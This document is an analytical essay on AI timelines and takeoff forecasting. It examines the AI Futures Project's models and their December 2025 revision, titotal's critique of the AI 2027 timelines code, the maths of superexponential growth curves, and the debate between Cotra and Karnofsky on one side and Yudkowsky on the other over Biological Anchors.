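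Forecasters can use a model to find where they disagree and still not resolve the disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project run the same model with different inputs. Kokotajlo's median for how fast AI gains research taste is 3 on the model's scale, and Lifland's is 2.3. When a reader of the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) remarked that their forecasts were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

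Modellers can also use an explicit model to find out which arguments matter most. Epstein recommends varying its inputs over wide ranges to see which ones change the answer, and does not see how anyone could do this in their head. In the AI Futures Model, the time from automated coding to superintelligence is especially sensitive to how fast AI gains research taste, so research taste is worth measuring. In 2026, early results from an outside evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3.

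Some questions are hard even to approach without a calculation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. One could argue informally that many such waits would add up to years, or that they would hardly matter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the previous AI model is only slightly behind the new one. These figures are no more reliable than the takeoff model, but someone who expects the policy to gain a year or two now has to explain which part of the takeoff model is wrong.

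The group's remaining reason for giving models more weight is its best guess that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone, though Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 were too low. The track record of extrapolation supports timelines models more than takeoff models, which people build because they think AI research by AI may change the trend. A good record of extending trends is weak evidence that anyone can predict that change.

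### The revision of December 2025

The best example of what modelling can do is the AI Futures Project's correction of its own forecast. In December 2025 the group replaced the timelines model it had published alongside *AI 2027* that April. With Lifland's median inputs, the April model predicted that AI would take over all of a leading company's coding in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model gave December 2031, 3 to 5 years later. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

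| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Experiments need chips, which the April model ignored | 1 year |
| Companies add chips and staff more slowly | 1 year |
| New input estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Better modelling played a larger part than new evidence. The group attributed only 0.6 of the five years to time horizons growing more slowly than its earlier inputs predicted.

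Part of the two years in the first row came from a programming bug and an overly generous method of filling in the speed-ups between present AI and full coding automation. Another part came from an assumption the authors had not noticed. In the April model, if AI doubled the speed of software research and then never became more useful, software would improve twice as fast forever. Jones's equation shows why this is wrong. Faster research reaches the harder ideas sooner, so the growth rate jumps and then falls back towards the rate that growth in research inputs can sustain. This leaves a fixed head start of 1/β doublings. With Davidson and Houlden's central β of 0.25 and a doubling every three months, that is four doublings, or one year of software progress, whereas the April model would have added another year to the head start every year.

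The new model also made takeoff slower. In the old takeoff model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The authors had worked backwards to this figure from a guess about how long one stage would take human researchers. For the new model, they looked at how quickly AI systems had passed through the range of human ability on various measures. With Lifland's median inputs and only research taste improving, each doubling now took 20 percent longer than the last. The doublings still got shorter in 38 percent of runs.

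Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation could not be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five, and that events would roughly follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two. When he noticed that these intuitions conflicted with the model, he decided that they were probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

The model's output changed by 3 to 5 years, but the forecasters' own medians for coding automation moved by only about two, from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo and from 2030 to 2032 for Lifland, who had never fully believed the April model. The newer medians are for a slightly easier milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects several newspapers that made the change look larger by comparing the year the group once thought most likely with the new model's output.

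Critics can fairly object that a forecast that moves by years when its equations are rewritten was never exact, and that nobody should have taken "January 2027" literally. Defenders reply that finding the error required writing the assumption in code. A forecaster could repeat "AI will double the pace of research" for years without deciding whether the doubling lasts, but the code had to include an answer, which turned out to be wrong.

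The reply is good but incomplete, because readers can find a modeler's assumptions in the equations more easily than the modeler's omissions. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Model let a company benefit from new algorithms during takeoff without first spending time retraining its AI. Adding the training runs lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden had allowed for training time a year earlier, so the omission could have been noticed sooner. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* warns that there may be others like it. The spread of the simulated results does not account for such omissions, so readers should treat it as too narrow.

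### How the model took in new evidence

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, and it lists what changed. METR had revised its time horizon measurements and tested new systems, and the forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Someone who trusts the measurements but not Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6 can change that requirement back to three years and rerun the model.

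Writing down numbers also lets forecasters measure their accuracy. *AI 2027* is a story, but it contains many dated figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on those figures was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75 percent. Forecasters can use the measured pace to update the timeline. At 65 percent, the takeoff that the story sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

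METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic was a much harder test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the report implies AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by then at under 4 percent. They kept only the simulated runs that matched the new figure, and in these the median date for AI that makes all human AI researchers obsolete was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept. After also considering simpler extrapolations, all the forecasters now expect such AI in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

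The under-4-percent figure is a point in favour of explicit models. A forecaster who had predicted "some acceleration" could have taken METR's report as confirmation, whereas Lifland and colleagues had to admit that their model was wrong and look for the reason.

But the same episode weakens the December 2025 example. The largest change in that revision was to assume a smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding, and the revised model then underestimated that speed-up. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The correction for diminishing returns was still sound, because the old assumption was a mistake regardless of what happened next, but fixing one error can make a forecast worse if another error had been cancelling it out. The discarded model may have been closer to the truth on the size of the early speed-up. Kokotajlo's intuition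 that events would follow *AI 2027* with a delay of a year or two also looks better today than the model he deferred to, if the new forecasts are roughly right.

### Limits that the defenders accept

The AI Futures Project says that nobody should trust its model completely, and that only some of the inputs rest on data while the others are intuitive guesses. Its models have also not always driven its forecasts. In the August 2026 interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP, Lifland says that the timelines and takeoff calculations published with the scenario were mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning. They influenced the story a little, for example in the spacing of its milestones, but moving the takeoff to another year would have required too much rewriting.

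Kokotajlo adds that before using a detailed model, people should ask whether AGI is possible at all, whether credible experts take it seriously, and whether a simple argument shows that there is nothing to worry about. The model's details are useful mainly to people who have already concluded that AGI within a decade is a serious possibility. Changing the inputs won't resolve a reader's doubts about that, because the equations assume that AI can eventually do the research.

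He also trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. He considers it the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but few people have studied the subject and nobody understands it well. Even on timelines he does not trust it very much, though he trusts no other single method more. When he published the December 2025 forecasts, he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, for the time being, than better evidence about any of the inputs.

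## The case that some models only restate their authors' guesses

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the roughly 300 lines of code in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project replaced six months later. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) found little support in data or theory for the model's main assumptions, and warned that people who overcomplicate a model risk building in the answer they want.

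*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts the arrival of superhuman coders, which is where takeoff starts in *AI 2027*, rather than takeoff itself. It defines a *superhuman coder* as AI capable and efficient enough that the leading company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The AI doesn't need research taste. Takeoff models describe a period even further from anything observed, so objections that succeed against this model are likely to apply to them too.

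### Two routes to a date

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of tasks that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80 percent of the time, and calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought this would take a horizon of ten working years, with a range of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The horizon at first doubles every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and about 3.5 months for the period since 2024.

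Each run of the simulation then follows one of three curves. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to steady doubling and 45 percent to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The remaining 10 percent went to growth in which each doubling takes 10 percent longer. The model also speeds up growth in every run to reflect AI's help with AI research.

The more complicated method, which Lifland trusted more, begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best human on it, and then add time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch also supplied inputs for this method. The median dates for a superhuman coder were:

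| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | none |
| Benchmark method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### A curve that reaches infinity in 45 months

The superexponential curve drew the most criticism. Let T be the time the first doubling takes and α the fraction by which each later doubling is shorter. After n doublings, the time elapsed is

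t = T + T(1−α) + T(1−α)² + … + T(1−α)^(n−1) = (T/α) · (1 − (1−α)^n)

As n grows, (1−α)^n shrinks towards zero, so t never exceeds T/α. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of it. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon.

Suppose the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years. A working year is 2,000 hours, so the horizon must grow 80,000-fold, which takes about 16.3 doublings. The formula gives 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 months. Now suppose the best AI can manage only 15-nanosecond tasks. Its horizon is 60 billion times shorter and needs about 36 more doublings, yet the formula gives just under 45 months, only eight months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the extra doublings would add more than 13 years.

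The formula gives no meaningful answer for dates beyond the 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

This arithmetic covers only the superexponential runs and leaves out the separate speed-up from AI research, which would shorten all these times. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the full simulation with a starting point of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. But the median moved to 2035, because more than half the runs follow curves on which the starting point matters a good deal.

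The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, answers this objection by treating the doubling time as dependent on how capable AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time has fallen to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. Under that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and some 160 years to reach 15 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* defends the model along similar lines, arguing that the chances of acceleration were estimates for AI as it stood in 2025, so anyone who starts the model earlier has to delay the acceleration.

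This resolves the nanosecond problem, but even with the starting horizon at its true value, the date depends heavily on α, which the April model fixed at exactly 10 percent in every superexponential run. Growth from 15 minutes to ten working years takes 28 months if α is 15 percent and 73 months if it is zero. Lifland had already given α a range in a May 2025 update, though this moved his median by only a month.

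### Eleven data points and many curves

METR's 11 measurements were too few to settle the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. The first was the superexponential curve, with α at 8.4 percent. The second, which titotal invented, also grows faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity. Both fit the measurements about equally well. By 2030, the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives a horizon of a few months.

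titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points matter, and endorsed none of them. They reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required at very different dates.

| Story behind the curve | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The model's own superexponential curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
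| The fast doubling of 2024 and 2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative superexponential curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The authors liked this exercise and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog, but they and titotal disagreed about what follows from it. titotal sided with METR, which had declined to fit anything more elaborate than an exponential to so few points. By titotal's count, the time-horizon method had nine adjustable numbers and the benchmark method about fourteen. Lifland replied that past data should not constrain the forecast so tightly, because the measurements are noisy and come from three different sets of tasks, and the trend may not continue anyway. That is a reasonable view of the data, but if they are too weak to count against the superexponential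 curve, they are also too weak to count for it, as the authors acknowledge, and the 45 percent probability given to that curve must rest on something else.

### What titotal found in the code

Some of the other problems titotal found were plain mistakes. The model assumes that AI already made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and, on Lifland's inputs, will make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrive. When titotal ran the equations backwards in time, they implied that progress in 2025 was 66 percent faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic had estimated in the same write-up that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. The equations also implied that researchers in 2022 worked more slowly than they would have with no AI at all.

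The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the gain from AI (the speed minus 1) to grow by a constant factor for each unit of progress, from 0.1 to 7.5, which puts the speed at 1.87 halfway through. The code instead applied the constant factor to the whole speed, from 1.1 to 8.5, which puts it at 3.06. Fixing this made Lifland's median nine months later. The fix also made the superexponential curve match METR's past measurements much better. The authors credit this partly to luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing, and say they would have found the bug if they had.

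For the benchmark method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores on RE-Bench and extended it to 1.5, roughly the score of the best human, which it reached in 2026. titotal could not find this result anywhere in the simulation. The code instead drew the date from ranges that the forecasters had typed in: August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic, and September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word because one of the write-up's tables did include the ranges. Lifland and Jurkovic say that the fitted curve informed their ranges, and agree that they should have made this clearer.

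titotal also objected that the curve's upper limit, a score of 2.0, was a guess. Here the authors have the better argument. When titotal let the data choose the limit, the curve levelled off at about 0.5, although METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. Someone who knows that higher scores are possible should not pretend otherwise for the sake of a purely statistical fit. The authors nevertheless concluded that the whole RE-Bench step had little point, blamed its survival partly on lack of time, and left it out of the next model.

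The rest of the benchmark method consists mostly of direct estimates. After a stage that extends time horizons, the forecasters list six further gaps:

- working in very large codebases
- working from vague instructions without automatic feedback
- handling several connected projects
- learning the specialised work of an AI company
- becoming cheap and fast enough
- anything they have not thought of

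The median estimates for these six gaps add up to about 17 months of progress for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch. The median dates in the table above follow the same order. Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for the date at which AI masters RE-Bench, and FutureSearch's estimate for the time-horizon stage was the shortest of the three. The four years between their results therefore come largely from different guesses about the six gaps. This part of the model comes close to literally restating its authors' guesses.

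*Comments on AI 2027* also argues that such lists may be incomplete. People have poor intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover more gaps when AI closes the known ones. A reply on the same page says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but accepts the warning and notes that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess. The forecasters allowed for unknown gaps, but their allowances ranged from 3 months to almost 15 months.

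*AI 2027* included a graph of METR's measurements with a curve rising steeply to superhuman coders in March 2027. Lifland had drawn the curve separately from the model to give a rough idea, with each doubling supposedly 15 percent easier than the last instead of 10. The original graph also left out the two earliest AI systems and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, and Kokotajlo later posted versions of the graph with new AI systems added, and suggested that the new points supported their prediction.

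The authors apologised, and later found that a bug had also given the curve the wrong shape. They point out that the model's typical path to March 2027 was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so the new systems would have looked like stronger support if they had plotted that path instead. Even so, a reader who judged the model by how well the points followed the published curve was not comparing them with the model's actual path.

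### The authors' defence

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the errors and paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same amount. Fixing all the problems the two critics raised, and a few the authors found themselves, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. The authors call this change substantial but normal for a young field. They do not think it overturns their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

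Most of their defence is about using judgement where there are no data. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to past data before anyone based decisions on it. The authors reply that no model of AI far beyond today's can meet this standard, and that a forecaster who leaves out a factor for lack of data is still relying on judgement. Someone who expects AI to speed up research, but has no measurements of it, must either put an estimate into the model or adjust the model's result afterwards. The authors write that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone", and they think an estimate in the model is easier for others to see and criticise.

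They also argue that theirs was the least bad timelines model available, and they challenged others to do better. By publishing it, they showed readers why they took 2027 seriously and gave other modellers something to improve. The model also produced predictions about the years before superhuman coders, which readers could compare with events. titotal declined to offer an alternative, expecting that it would also be shaky and would only make people overconfident. Ben West, a commenter, found this confusing. Even if no model meets titotal's standard, people who have to plan for AI still need something to rely on.

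Thane, a commenter on LessWrong, replied that being the least bad does not make a forecast good. Another commenter, JWS, cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake US output. JWS thought that even if those were the best forecasts available, people would have been better off with no formal forecast. Mowshowitz agreed with Thane that a model must meet some minimum standard, but thought this one did.

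The two sides are partly answering different questions. titotal shows that the model cannot show which year to expect. The authors mostly defend the weaker claim that it makes an early date plausible, and several of titotal's own curves support that claim. But a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027 is a stronger claim, and it depends on how likely the superexponential curve is. In June 2025, Lifland's updated models gave a probability of about 25 to 40 percent by that date. He said that anyone very confident that growth is not superexponential, apart from the effect of AI on research, should give a significantly lower probability, though still above 10 percent.

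### Reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth

The April write-up gave four reasons to expect superexponential growth, and titotal considered them all weak. One was that companies had been releasing AI systems sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is, because older systems were finished well before their release dates. The authors agreed and dropped the argument. Another reason was the faster growth since 2024, which could equally be a temporary burst or a new steady rate.

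In December 2025 the authors explained the other two reasons in more detail. They said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45 percent.

The first reason, which METR had already given in its own paper, is based on the definition of a time horizon. If an AI can complete at least 80 percent of the tasks that human experts can, at every task length, its 80 percent time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite amount of effective compute, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

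titotal objected that an infinite horizon, taken literally, means a task that a person could finish only in infinite time. The authors answer that it requires no such task, only that the AI's success rate never falls below 80 percent as tasks get longer. Lifland offers a thought experiment. Imagine human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal, so that they can make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, whatever the length of the task. The programmers must be able to recognise a successful attempt, and the 2 percent must not shrink as tasks get longer. Lifland is not certain that an AI would meet such conditions, but thinks it more likely than not.

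The second reason is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly within a long task, so an AI that improves at them should improve on many long tasks at once. titotal doubted that this applies to present AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

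In the discussion, titotal also asked what the curve would mean in practice. With the model's median inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, even without the research speed-up. Companies could not add much computing power, data or staff in that time, so something else would have to make the AI reliable on tasks ten times as long. The best available explanation is that an AI that can notice and repair its own mistakes may need little more to keep going indefinitely. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that AI had already reached this stage on software tasks whose results are easy to check. The argument is much weaker for work where mistakes are hard to recognise.

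Both reasons are informal arguments, and the one from infinite horizons is good, but neither shows when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. The model needs a number for each. Lifland tried to estimate α from his own experience of coding, without working out beforehand what his answers would imply for the forecast. He compared how hard it is to go from one hour to four, from one week to four, and from one year to four. Comparing hours with weeks gave an α of about 7 percent, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30 percent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7 percent and after 15 months at 30 percent. For the new model he chose a median of 8 percent, partly because 30 percent fitted past data badly. The data therefore ruled out 30 percent, but the 8 percent was still largely based on one person's impression of how programming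 gets harder.

### Evidence, intuition or a check on a story

Commenters who accepted most of these facts still disagreed about what kind of thing the model was. Thane had never relied much on its calculations, but would have felt let down after mistaking them for straightforward extrapolations of existing trends. Thane thought a forecaster who chooses the type of curve, then uses intuition to set inputs that strongly affect the result, might as well draw the graph by hand. Thane did give these intuitions some weight because they came from well-informed people with a good record. But a reader who already knows that the authors expect superhuman coders around 2027 learns little more from a graph showing the same thing.

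Lifland accepted much of this. He said he had tried not to choose inputs to suit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the number of free choices was a reason to distrust the forecast. But he maintained that the forecast was more than intuition, because METR's measurements and the RE-Bench scores constrained it somewhat.

Another commenter, Habryka, thought that both critics and defenders were taking the calculation too seriously. Habryka argued that the authors' beliefs came from a much richer picture of how AI would develop than any formal model could hold, and compared the timelines model to a rough estimate that a writer makes in an essay to check that the main idea is not absurd. Habryka wanted critics to argue with the scenario instead. Lifland's remarks to AXRP partly fit this view. He said that the team had tried to get the broad points right,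 including the timeline, and had then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely.

Checking a scenario against the trend is informative only if the scenario could have failed, and Thane doubted that this one could. Someone free to choose the curve and its inputs can make almost any story fit the trend, as titotal's six curves show. Thane preferred METR's plain exponential because METR had measured it without reference to anyone's views about 2027. The reply was that the exponential needs judgement too. METR's tasks are well specified and easy to score, and measuring AI on writing or graphic design instead would give very different time horizons. A forecaster who uses METR's trend to date automated AI research has to assume a good deal about how similar that research is to METR's tasks.

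Kokotajlo then said that the team had first placed AGI in 2027 because that was his median, which came from general arguments and a crude early version of the benchmark method. Later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team kept the scenario's dates because he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but he said it would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. He considered Habryka's description roughly right but thought it understated the role of the calculations.

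A model that changes its authors' minds does more than restate what they already thought, but the model that shifted Kokotajlo's estimate by a year contained a bug that changed its result by nine months and other faults with larger effects. Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, and hardly any of the scenario's reviewers had looked at it. The authors also expected a result close to 2027, so that date may have seemed too reasonable to investigate. A result of 2060 would probably have led them to look for errors.

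JWS agreed with the blogger nostalgebraist that readers who rejected the arguments for an imminent intelligence explosion before seeing the model would still reject them afterwards. JWS thought this was to be expected when so little data fits so many theories, and that the value of such work is in making the underlying arguments explicit. Gregory Lewis, another commenter, concluded that if people must use models this rough, they should use many, including some in which progress slows or stops, and give this one very little weight.

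Making a model's arguments public helps only if readers can find the important ones. One commenter complained that the assumptions that most constrained the results appeared only in appendices, not in the public presentation. The complaint is fair for this model. The rule that each doubling takes 10 percent less time appeared in a table in one of five research supplements, with no reason given for choosing 10 percent. The runs labelled "exponential" were not exponential in time, because the research speed-up applied to them too. By titotal's reading of the graphs, removing that speed-up from Lifland's version of the benchmark method delayed the median by four years.

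The graph at the top of the supplement had included FutureSearch's much later forecast, which showed readers that different inputs give different answers. But the authors had not said that the supplement's forecast depended heavily on intuition. Lifland explained that he had thought this was obvious for any AGI forecast, and had worried that a prominent warning would lead some readers to dismiss the work entirely. In December 2025 the authors added the warning, along with a note that the "exponential" label does not account for the speed-up from AI research.

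Lifland also pointed out that sceptics could enter their own inputs and see what happened. This helps someone who thinks α should be 5 percent, but not someone who prefers titotal's alternative curve, because no value of α produces that curve. A reader also could not tell from the list of inputs that such a curve fits the same 11 points.

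## The case for informal argument

A reader who prefers titotal's alternative curve can write a new equation for it. A more basic criticism is that a model may calculate the wrong quantity. Changing its equations or inputs would not fix that, and an argument in words may be a better guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this criticism in 2021 of Biological Anchors, a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. The criticism also matters for takeoff, because Davidson's 2023 takeoff model took its estimate of the computing power AGI requires mostly from Biological Anchors.

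### The Biological Anchors calculation

In *Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, which means AI capable of changing the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She began with the number of operations that training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody can measure this, so she took estimates from biology:

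- a human lifetime of learning, or about 10^24 operations, as in Davidson and Houlden's model
- a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain
- a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes
- evolution, or everything that animals' nervous systems computed on the way to human beings, about 10^41 operations

The brain-sized network would perform about 10^16 operations a second and learn from about 10^13 examples. If each example takes one second to run, training takes 10^16 × 10^13, or 10^29 operations. But examples may take much longer for work such as managing a project, where results appear only after months or years. If each example takes a quarter of an hour, the total is about 10^32, and if it takes thirty years, about 10^38. Cotra spread 65 percent of her probability over short, medium and long versions of this estimate. She gave 5 percent to the lifetime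 estimate, 10 percent each to the genome and evolution estimates, and 10 percent to the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

She then projected how much effective compute the richest AI project could buy. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halve every two and a half years, a dollar buys about 17 million times as much effective compute after thirty years. She also expected projects to spend much more. Her probability for each year is the share of her distribution that lies below the amount the richest project could buy that year. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

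### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argues with a series of forecasters in imaginary conversations. The earliest is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

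According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Not knowing either of the other two was enough to make his predicted date unreliable, however carefully he studied the retina or the chip industry. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated the mistake with a different number from biology.

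Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that neurons and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that the two also use computation in very different ways, and that forecasters overlook this only because they know less about how each uses computation.

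If Yudkowsky is right, refining the calculation adds nothing. Cotra gave wide ranges and several alternative estimates, but he thought these would mainly make her report seem more authoritative. In his view, so much uncertainty should have persuaded her to abandon the model. He expected no good information about timing until AGI was close, and he avoided naming a median year because he feared that a stated number would be worse than his intuition. He admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

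The comparison with energy is a stronger argument against Moravec than against Cotra. In 1988 nobody had a general way to turn more computing into more ability. Yudkowsky himself recounts that even in 2007, the winning entry in a competition to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because researchers had no standard way to get better results from one much larger model. By 2020 they could get better results by training larger networks. Computing therefore had a link to ability that electrical power lacked, though this link does not make the brain or evolution a good guide to how much computing AGI needs.

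### A bound instead of a date

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had found but still thought the method useful. He also replied to Yudkowsky directly. His argument has only a few steps. If a brute-force method would produce transformative AI given enough computing, and someone will be able to afford that much by a certain date, then someone will probably have built such AI by about that date, either by that method or a cheaper one.

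This argument doesn't depend on researchers using the brute-force method. If they find a better one, as Yudkowsky expected, AI arrives sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated the point and answered that the brute-force method might not work at all. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design probably would work, given decades of further innovation.

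Karnofsky and Yudkowsky thus ultimately disagree about a premise that neither of them calculated. Later events favour Karnofsky, since networks descended from GPT-3 are far more capable than it was. But developers also added new training methods, so they never tested exactly the design that Yudkowsky doubted.

Yudkowsky also had trouble with his own position, because he dismissed Cotra's estimate as irrelevant to the date while saying that it was predictably too late. When one of his imaginary opponents points out the tension, he concedes that the objection is partly fair. He replies that the method tells us very little, and that he thinks its dates are too late on other grounds, mainly that knowledge accumulates and so the minimum resources needed to build a mind keep falling. That is a good argument for expecting AGI earlier than Cotra's estimate, and it doesn't require a numerical forecast.

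Many readers wanted more from Biological Anchors than a soft upper bound. Such a bound is a reason to expect transformative AI by about a certain date, but not a reason to think it won't come sooner. Karnofsky accepted that people with independent reasons to expect AI soon had no cause to change their minds. His own median was around 2060, while some people he knew drew medians of fifteen years or less from the same report. Cotra herself treated 2052 as a rough central estimate, because she thought that data shortages, the need for testing and other delays might offset the routes that need less computation.

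Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, in particular because algorithms have improved much faster than Cotra assumed. If AGI arrives in the next few years, her central estimate will have been decades too late, but Karnofsky's bound will have been correct. The bound was still useful in 2020 for people who thought advanced AI was too remote to consider.

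### Two arguments about takeoff

Yudkowsky's longest argument about takeoff is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It is about the returns on reinvested intelligence, meaning how much more thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Part of his evidence is the evolution of the human brain, which roughly tripled in size over a few million years. A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection favours it only if the extra ability outweighs these disadvantages. Since brains kept growing, Yudkowsky infers that the returns to better brains did not diminish steeply over that range. AI that does AI research would also reinvest its gains, which evolution never did because a cleverer ancestor did not produce better mutations.

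The argument relies on a weak inference from what helped our ancestors survive to what helps researchers make discoveries. Early humans may have benefited from larger brains because they competed with one another, or because they had a growing culture to learn from, but we can't infer from either explanation how much harder each improvement to AI will be than the last.

The point about reinvestment is stronger. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, around 2004, why chips should keep improving at the same pace for decades after AI matched humans. He reasoned that human thinking had produced the trend, so thinking that ran on ever faster chips ought to change it. This implies that progress should be faster than it would be with human researchers alone, but whether it also keeps accelerating depends on r.

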